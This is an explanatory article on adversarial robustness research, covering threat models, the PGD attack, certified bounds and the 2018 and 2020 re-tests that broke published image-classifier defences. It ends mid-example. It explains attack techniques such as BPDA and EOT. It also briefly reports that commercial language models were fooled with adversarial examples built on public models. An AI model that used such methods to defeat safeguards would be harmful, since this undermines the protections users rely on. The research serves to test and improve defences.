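# Adversarial robustness research: how chasing scores without standardised tests misled the field

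## How robustness is measured, and why a weak attack raises the score

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone alters its input to make it fail. Research on it took off around 2013, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories) give a wrong answer. Work since then has covered attacks, which are procedures for finding such changes, and defences, which are ways of building or training a model to withstand them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reported more than 3,000 papers on the subject, and found it often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail.

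A paper that proposes a defence normally reports a robustness score, and the trouble starts with how researchers get that score.

### The rules of the attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. This definition is too loose for measurement, because an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. Every evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which states the rules for the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these rules into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

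The most common rule limits how much an attacker can change each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The usual threat model lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 up or down. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, since their software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The limit is small so that the true label should stay the same, as a picture of a frog still shows a frog after every value changes by 8. A much larger limit would not ensure this, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

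This rule is narrow. Rotating a picture generally breaks it, as do many colour changes that would not fool a person. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues defend the rule because a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and because a precise rule at least lets people compare results.

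An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, its parameters and its defence, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Evaluators of image classifiers usually assume white-box access, following a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks that were designed without considering the defence being tested. To design an adaptive attack, an evaluator uses knowledge of the particular defence to work out why existing attacks might fail against it and how to get round that. An evaluator with complete white-box access can still run only a static test, by using an off-the-shelf algorithm with its default settings.

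### From accuracy to robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with |δ|∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image and |δ|∞ is the largest change to any single value. An image counts as robust only if no allowed δ makes the model misclassify it. In practice, papers report the share of images that survive the attacks someone tried, which can be higher than the share that are robust because those attacks may miss a δ that works.

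The attack that most evaluations start from is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. PGD keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, by repeating three steps:

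1. Follow the slope: compute, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Step: move every value a small fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project: pull any value that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed value.

In symbols, with α for the step size, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

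Adversarial training uses the same procedure to build a defence. During training, PGD alters each image to cause an error under the model's current parameters, and the model learns to give the altered image its correct label.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with seven steps of size 2 inside the limit of 8, and then attacked it in several ways. One attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older procedure that takes a single full-sized step. In another, they computed adversarial examples on an undefended copy of the network and used them against the defended one.

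| Attack on the same network, limit 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Nothing about the network changes from row to row. Someone who had run only the replayed attack could have reported a defence that loses barely a point under attack, and the same algorithm with the same number of steps, aimed at the network itself, takes off another 36 points. Going from 7 steps to 20 costs 4 more. (It is hard to think of a real attacker who could afford 7 steps and not 20.)

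A stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy further, because PGD stops at a local peak of the loss and a higher peak may exist elsewhere in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks were all nearly the same height, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on slopes alone would do much better, though isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reduced the public version's accuracy to 44.04% with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

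### Why the exact figure is out of reach

To compute robust accuracy exactly, an evaluator would have to determine, for each test image, whether any allowed change fools the model. Under the 8/255 rule, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole values, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single image, far too many to try. Random sampling is also unreliable, because failures can be very rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion. An attacker who follows the gradient, however, may find it directly.

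A cleverer approach uses the network's structure. Many image classifiers consist of linear operations separated by ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves a linear problem, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and a solver may have to check every one, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. Reluplex, an early solver, puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. Even so, it could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change to one input of a network with 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

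Faster computers don't remove the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems that would all have efficient algorithms if any one of them did. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported then, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

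Approximating the answer is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the smallest adversarial change to the input of a network with n neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves this for a threat model that limits the sum of the changes. If the hard cases depended on finely tuned weights, adding a little noise to the weights might make them easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) rules out any general guarantee that it would, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

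These results concern worst cases, and particular networks can be easier to verify. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed an exact figure for a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest, so the robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. Their method gains speed because many ReLUs stay on, or stay off, across the whole allowed region and need no splitting. However, it depends heavily on how the network was trained, and exact methods still don't scale to the large models that compete for the best scores. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still describe exact verifiers as taking exponential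 time in the worst case and adversarially trained networks as hard to verify.

### Two bounds, and an error that goes one way

Evaluators can still close in on the number from both sides. If 60 of 100 images survive an attack, robust accuracy is at most 60%, because anything the attack missed can only bring the figure down. From below, a certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change fools the model on a given image, so the share of images with a certificate is a figure that robust accuracy cannot fall short of:

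certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this ordering to check its proofs, since an attack that pushed accuracy below the certified level would have exposed a mistake in them.

The lower bound is usually loose. Interval bound propagation, a simple way to compute one, starts with the range of values each pixel may take and works out, layer by layer, the range of each unit's output. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst combination of final outputs, the image is certified as robust. But the calculation treats the ranges as independent when the units' outputs vary together. The ranges therefore come to include outputs that no allowed image could produce, and many robust images are not certified.

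Training a network to be certifiable narrows the gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein report one such MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Melis and colleagues note that such training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A certificate for the test images also doesn't prove anything about other images. So the scores that defence papers publish are mostly upper bounds, and how close they are to the true robust accuracy depends on the attack.

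Anyone can verify an adversarial example by feeding it to the model, seeing the wrong answer and checking that the change to the image stays within the limit. A failed attack is much weaker evidence. The model may be robust on that image, or the evaluator may have stopped too early, chosen a bad step size, or followed gradients that the defence had made useless without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because people apply them incorrectly, in ways that can be corrected.

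*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) gives an example. DEEPSEC was a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and its developers reported that FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time against an MNIST network. Carlini re-implemented the attack and got 66% on the same network. A badly implemented attack misses images that a correct one would cause the network to misclassify. As long as the evaluator keeps to the threat model, such mistakes can only raise the reported score, which then overestimates the defence's robustness.

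### Counting with more than one attack

Any single attack may miss weaknesses, so careful evaluators run several and must then combine the results. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images before any attack. Attack A breaks 20 of the 90 and attack B breaks 35, including 10 that both attacks break.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 90 − 20 | 70% |
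| Attack B alone | 90 − 35 | 55% |
| An image counts as lost if either attack breaks it | 90 − (20 + 35 − 10) | 45% |
| Average of the two scores | (70 + 55) / 2 | 62.5% |

Robust accuracy requires a correct answer under every allowed change, so an image counts as a failure if either attack succeeds. The figure to report is therefore 45%, although even that is only an upper bound. The 62.5% average describes an attacker who picks A or B at random for each image and doesn't try the other if the first fails. Averaging also rewards bad testing, because adding a third attack that breaks nothing raises the average to 71.7% while the image-by-image count stays at 45%.

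DEEPSEC averaged results across attacks in this way. Carlini objected that its CIFAR-10 results ranked one defence highest for average security, although real attacks had already shown it to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. For some networks the counting method hardly matters, because the strong attacks break nearly the same images, but an evaluator can't know this beforehand. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack in AutoAttack leaves 44.28% accuracy, about a quarter of a point more than all four together.

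In the February 2025 position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues blame misplaced objectives for much of the field's slow progress over the past decade. They argue that researchers concentrated on improving benchmark numbers and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation, so many defences looked effective until later tests showed that most were flawed. They add that work on large language models risks repeating this mistake.

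## Nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded every one with an attack tailored to it. They also found that testing with the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

The following year the two of them joined Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, to re-test defences from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to a March 2018 *Wired* article, which Zeus News reposted, Athalye claimed on a web page to have broken the defences in seven of the new papers three days after the conference announced its selection. Some of the seven papers came from Google, Amazon and Stanford. Researchers disputed details of the claims but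 rarely the general message.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines nine papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they gave attack algorithms useless slope information although adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

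They attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper, with the same data, the same limit on changes and the same assumptions about what the attacker knows. They point out that a defence can often be fooled easily by changes that go slightly over the limit but that nobody would notice. Doing so would not have disproved the published claims. By staying within each threat model, they showed that the claims were false as stated and that the original evaluations were at fault. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they made the task harder by counting an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a particular wrong answer, chosen at random beforehand.

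### How a defence can spoil the slope

Software makes two passes through the network to compute the slope that PGD follows. The forward pass runs the picture through the network's layers to get an output and a loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the layers' slopes together, from the last layer to the first, until it reaches the pixels. A single layer with a useless slope makes the whole product useless.

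Athalye and colleagues use the term *shattered gradients* for slopes that are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defence isn't smooth. Many defences clean up a picture before classifying it, for example by rounding its colours to fewer levels. Rounding works like a staircase, with zero slope almost everywhere and no defined slope at the jumps. Multiplying by that zero leaves the attacker with no information about which way to change the picture.

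Their remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves in roughly the same way. If g is the clean-up step and f is the classifier, then g(x) looks much like x, because a clean-up that changed the picture a lot would ruin ordinary accuracy. The stand-in can therefore be a function that leaves the picture alone, with a slope of 1:

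∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker uses the defence to clean the picture, computes the slope of the classifier without the defence at the cleaned picture, and uses that slope to alter the original. Each step is slightly off, so the attack often needs more steps, but over many steps the direction is good enough. The attacker must keep the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and didn't work at all against another.

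*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that add randomness when they classify a picture, by resizing it at random, say, or by switching off random units in the network. The slope for one random draw shows how to fool the model under that draw, and the next draw will be different. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had published with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker aims at the average output over all the draws. With t for a random transformation and 𝔼 for the average over the distribution it comes from:

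∇ₓ 𝔼[ f(t(x)) ]  =  𝔼[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]  ≈  (1/k) · [ ∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)) ]

At each step the attacker draws k transformations, computes a slope for each and averages them, which works because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Against one of the nine defences, k = 10 gave useful slopes. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of transformations, not which one the defence will draw, and under all nine threat models the attacker knows that distribution.

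*Exploding and vanishing gradients* tend to occur when a defence repeats a computation, using each output as the next input. Computing the gradient through such a loop means multiplying hundreds of slopes, as in an extremely deep network. Two hundred factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻⁶⁰, and two hundred factors of two to about 10⁶⁰. Gradients this small or this large don't provide a useful direction.

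The remedy here is a change of variables. Suppose the loop g moves any picture to the nearest one that some image generator h can produce. The attacker then searches only among pictures of the form x = h(z), where z is the list of numbers the generator starts from. The loop should leave such a picture unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker has to compute slopes only through f(h(z)), which doesn't contain the loop.

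### Thermometer encoding, from claim to re-test

One explanation of adversarial examples is that neural networks behave in a largely linear way, so thousands of tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the output. Thermometer encoding is an attempt to break this linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of digits, one per threshold. A digit is 1 if the value exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten thresholds, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 doesn't change the digits, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to 1.

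PGD can't run directly on such an input, so the designers put serious effort into an adaptive attack of their own, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). An encoded network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against LS-PGA at the usual limit of 0.031 (the 8/255 of the previous section). The designers then added adversarial training, using seven steps of LS-PGA to generate the training examples. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported that the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack had risen from 50.00% to 79.16%, which would have been an enormous advance had it held up.

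Athalye and colleagues noticed that in the original evaluation, oddly, an attack that made no use of the encoded network had done more damage than one with full access to it. The more damaging attack used adversarial examples computed on a different network, one with ordinary adversarial training, and reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%.

For the backward pass they replaced the digits with a smooth version. For a pixel value x and the k-th of l thresholds, the stand-in is

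τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For the value 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36 and so on down to 0.06, then four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives back the original digits. (Athalye and colleagues write that the entries should be rounded down, but this must be a slip, as it would turn every digit into 0.) Unlike the digits, the stand-in has a slope, so the attacker can tell whether to raise or lower the pixel's value.

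With BPDA, the accuracy of the network with encoding alone fell to 1% at half the usual limit and to 0% at the full limit, no better than a network with no defence. For the version with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. Adversarial training without encoding achieves well above 30%, so the encoding had weakened the defence while raising its reported score by almost 30 points. They attribute the low accuracy to the network having been trained against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and not against anything like the stronger one.

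### What the re-test left of the nine

| Defence | Data and limit | Original figure | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations* | ImageNet, 0.01 (ℓ₂) | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | designers' own attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | results mostly for a one-step attack | 0% |
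| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend* | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ₂) | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

An ℓ₂ limit caps the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value, and the two papers that use one scale it differently. Asterisks mark defences whose designers proposed combining them with adversarial training, and the figures in those rows are for the defence alone. PixelDefend uses an image generator to "purify" pictures before classification. Its 9% accuracy counts as a complete break, since guessing among ten classes would get 10%. PixelDefend also added nothing to adversarial training when Athalye and colleagues combined the two.

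The defence based on random resizing and padding had the best credentials of the nine. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each picture by a small random amount and then padded it randomly with zeros, which allowed 12,528 different patterns. They combined this defence with an adversarially trained network and entered it in a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, which had 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists their entry second. The same network without random resizing and padding came 56th.

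Every entry in the competition faced the same set of attacks, however, so it was a static test. Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who took all the patterns into account, but dismissed the idea as "computationally impossible". Their strongest test used 21 fixed patterns, and the defence kept 32.8% accuracy on one widely used network. But EOT needs only a fresh random sample of patterns at each step, not all 12,528. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong on all ten random draws.

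Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure of how an input sits among its neighbours, and Ma and colleagues had used it to detect adversarial examples. They told Athalye's team that they didn't mean it as a defence, but they had argued that it was hard to evade, because an attack they built to lower the measure never worked. Athalye and colleagues traced that failure to the slope. It points towards or away from the input's current nearest neighbours, and those are not the neighbours it ought to have. They then ignored the detector altogether and simply made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, against 98% of untouched pictures. (The 5% in the table can't be the last word either. An appendix gives 2% at the smaller limit of 0.015, and anything that works at 0.015 is also allowed at 0.031.)

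Defense-GAN was the one defence partially broken. It searches an image generator's possible pictures for the one closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) had described it in *Defense-GAN* as effective against most common attack strategies. With a change of variables, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, so the principle behind the defence gives no protection. A perfect search would leave those pictures unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong. The real search is imprecise and alters them, which made the attack fail. An attack using BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, which left the 55% in the table.

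Carlini posed the rest as an open challenge. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues met it in a 2019 revision of their 2017 paper, *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also searched among the generator's pictures, but averaged over random noise so that the adversarial example would still work after a small change. With the same settings and limit that had produced the 55% accuracy, their attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. Athalye and colleagues had used a few settings that differed from the designers' recommendations, but even with the recommended settings, the new attack reduced accuracy to 5%.

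One of the zeros in the table resulted from a mistake. The defence in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) switched off random units in a network, mostly those with weak outputs, and averaged the answers from several runs. Carlini left out the averaging when he re-implemented the defence. To keep ordinary accuracy at about 83% without it, he had to switch off fewer units than the paper prescribed, so he attacked a weakened version. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report that the 2018 attack mostly fails on the correct version. When they aimed for a particular wrong answer, the attack succeeded less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

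However, adversarial examples computed on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that the defence's slopes were at fault. The two therefore ran the defended network forward but took the slopes from the undefended one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 verdict was right, but it had been based on faulty evidence. They could find the error only because both teams had released their code, and they think Carlini should have caught it as soon as his version needed a different setting from the one in the paper.

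Only the two defences based on adversarial training were as robust as their designers had claimed. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, slightly above the 45.8% they had measured themselves. Cascade adversarial training, a variant by Na and colleagues, also matched its claim, but that claim was only 16%, at a limit on the size of changes where the original method keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the modest claim to a correct evaluation, since Na's team had run a strong attack on their own defence. Athalye's team also notes that adversarial training was difficult at ImageNet scale, and that training on one kind of change gives limited protection against others.

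Defences against adversarial examples were still far from adequate in May 2026. That month, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues fooled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 using plain PGD run on publicly available models. They called the problem "still largely unsolved".

### Five signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect that the attack is faulty before crediting the defence. In each, a search does worse than would be possible if it worked properly.

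1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then go on improving, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck at a poor local peak of the loss.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. The white-box attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack, so a worse result means that the slopes are misleading.
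3. An attack with no limit on the changes fails on some images. Without a limit the attacker can replace the picture entirely, and no classifier can withstand that. Any image that survives does so because the attack didn't find the way.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a slope-based attack finds none. Trying 100,000 random changes is about the crudest search there is, and whatever it turns up was there for the better attack to find.
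5. A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful. Every change that fits within the small limit also fits within the large one, along with many others, so a flat curve shows that the attack isn't using the extra room.

Several of these signs were already visible in the papers' own results. Thermometer encoding did worse against borrowed adversarial examples than against the white-box attack. In Defense-GAN's tests, an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image fooled the weakest model on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%. In tests by Xie and colleagues with 21 patterns, the same network kept 32.8% accuracy under the one-step attack and 62.9% under a much more elaborate iterative attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the iterative attack looks for the smallest change that works and so leaves itself little margin. Xie and colleagues concluded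 that iterative attacks fit too closely to particular patterns, and that random patterns are therefore a good defence. They were right about the close fit, but it was a weakness of the attack, which an evaluator could fix by sampling new patterns at every step.

In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues said that everything in their examples of bad evaluation was standard practice. The designers had mostly set out to show that their defences worked. Athalye and colleagues recommended that evaluators instead make a serious attempt to prove the defence wrong, and consider it credible if that attempt fails. This means designing an adaptive attack once the defence is final, and another if the defence later changes.

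Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not catch every case, and an attack can fail without showing any of them. Even so, some later papers treated a defence as sound if none of the signs appeared. The advice to use adaptive attacks became the norm, but it did not prevent the same kind of error. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen newer defences and found that such errors persisted.

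## Thirteen defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

In February 2019, between those two re-tests, Athalye, Carlini, Mądry and six other researchers published guidelines for testing a defence. They put each item on their checklist because it would have revealed flaws in several broken defences they knew of. Researchers still use the list. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites it when explaining its choice of robustness test.

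If the bad evaluations of 2018 came from ignorance, later ones should have been better once researchers had good advice. The 2020 re-test gives some idea of whether they were.

### What the guidelines asked for

A defence paper must first state its threat model so that others can test its claim, and it must assume the attacker has white-box access. The defender may keep a few things secret, such as new random numbers for each picture, but only if they are easy to replace and an attacker can't work them out by querying the model.

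Adaptive attacks are the most important part of evaluating a defence. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so these attacks may well do badly against a new defence even if it isn't robust. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tried some attacks that took no account of the defence, to show that certain detectors couldn't withstand even those. They now regret not making that purpose explicit, and ask others not to cite the paper to justify such weak tests.

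The evaluator should also check that the attack has converged, meaning that more steps would not help. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. On CIFAR-10, 100 or 1,000 steps are generally enough, but attacks on some defences have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy against the limit on how much the attack may change the input, and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. The curve shows whether an attack does no better with a larger limit or fails even with no limit.

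Designers of defences should release their code and trained models, because even careful evaluations contain subtle mistakes and an eight-page paper can't specify everything. Athalye's team spent five times as long re-implementing the 2018 defences as testing them.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist in their guidelines is "neither necessary nor sufficient", and its first item is an instruction not to follow it mindlessly. They think a worthless defence could probably satisfy every item, and that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known, doesn't satisfy all of them.

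### How the thirteen were chosen and how far they fell

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in the 2017 re-test to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR or two other leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate some idea clearly, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. Because the sample wasn't random, the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they did report on every defence they had picked.

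Three of the thirteen papers, those on the sparse Fourier transform, the new training loss and the mixed-precision ensemble, turned out to have no adaptive test. The tests in the other ten varied a good deal. The ME-Net paper, whose defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, used BPDA and two attacks of its own. Many papers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

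| Defence | Data and limit | Before the re-test | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.1%; 50.0%* | 0%; 0.16%* |
| The Odds Are Odd | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected |
| Generative classifiers | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | above 0% even at 0.098 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST, number of pixels | over 75% at 55 pixels | typical picture fails at 15 pixels |
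| New training loss | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | speech, no limit | some attacks failed | every attack succeeded |
| Mixup inference* | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 35%; 50%* | 15%; 32%* |
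| Asymmetrical adversarial training* | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 30%; 55% | 11%; 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | CIFAR-10 | designers' attacks mostly failed | 0% |

Asterisks mark figures for networks with some form of adversarial training, which account for most of the accuracy that remained after the attacks. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, had 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. Adversarially trained networks were less robust with ME-Net or k-Winners-Take-All than without them, as had been the case with thermometer encoding in 2018. The speech defence did make attacks slightly harder, raising the typical change needed to the sound wave from 41 units to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

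### An attack that stopped too early

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, in this case the probabilities that each assigns to the classes. It gives little protection if a change to the input that fools one network also fools the rest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) therefore proposed training the networks to differ in the probabilities they assign to the wrong classes. Given a picture of a frog, every network should rank "frog" first, but one might rank "cat" second and another "truck". A change that pushes the first network towards "cat" should then have less effect on the second. During training, the designers rewarded the volume spanned by the networks' lists of wrong-class probabilities, treated as vectors. This volume is zero when two of the vectors point the same way.

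Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this defence that would distort the gradients, so ordinary attacks should have worked. The designers had run many, but three of them, PGD, BIM and MIM, are nearly the same. BIM differs from PGD only in starting from the original image instead of a random point nearby.

All three attacks ran for ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. A pixel could therefore move from its original value to the limit only if every step went the same way, and it couldn't reach the limit if it started from a random point on the opposite side of the original value. That may be why BIM tended to do better than PGD, a result Tramèr's team found odd. They were also suspicious because the ensemble had scored higher than a leading adversarially trained network, 30.4% against 27.8% at a limit of 0.02.

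They took the designers' own code and trained networks and changed the settings:

| Attack on the same ensemble, limit 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Adding the Brendel and Bethge attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the surviving pictures | 0% |

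Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged by then. The Brendel and Bethge attack instead starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves back towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers.

Doubling the number of steps would have revealed the problem. (The designers weren't ignoring the guidelines, though. Their paper came out in January 2019, a month earlier.)

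### A loss function that missed the goal

In the second case, running the attack for more steps would not have made it succeed. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) gave each class its own detector. For example, they trained the cat detector to give high scores to pictures of cats and low scores to pictures of anything else, even those an attacker had altered. In one version of the defence, an ordinary classifier names a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the picture. To succeed, an attacker has to make the classifier name a wrong class and make that class's detector accept the picture.

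Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold, because the designers seemed to have done everything right. The defence was simple, with no obvious source of obfuscated gradients, and the designers had written an attack specially for it. For a picture of true class y, let z(i) be the classifier's score for class i and h(i) the score from that class's detector. The attack tried to increase

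- the largest z(i) with i ≠ y, minus z(y), while the classifier still answered y;
- the largest h(i) with i ≠ y, once the classifier answered something else.

The second line is wrong. Suppose the picture shows a frog, the classifier now labels it "cat", and detectors accept any score above 0. The cat detector gives −3 and the truck detector −1. The attack raises the largest detector score, which is the truck's, to 2. This increases the loss by 3 and uses up the attack's small allowance of changes, but the defence still rejects the picture because it checks only the cat detector.

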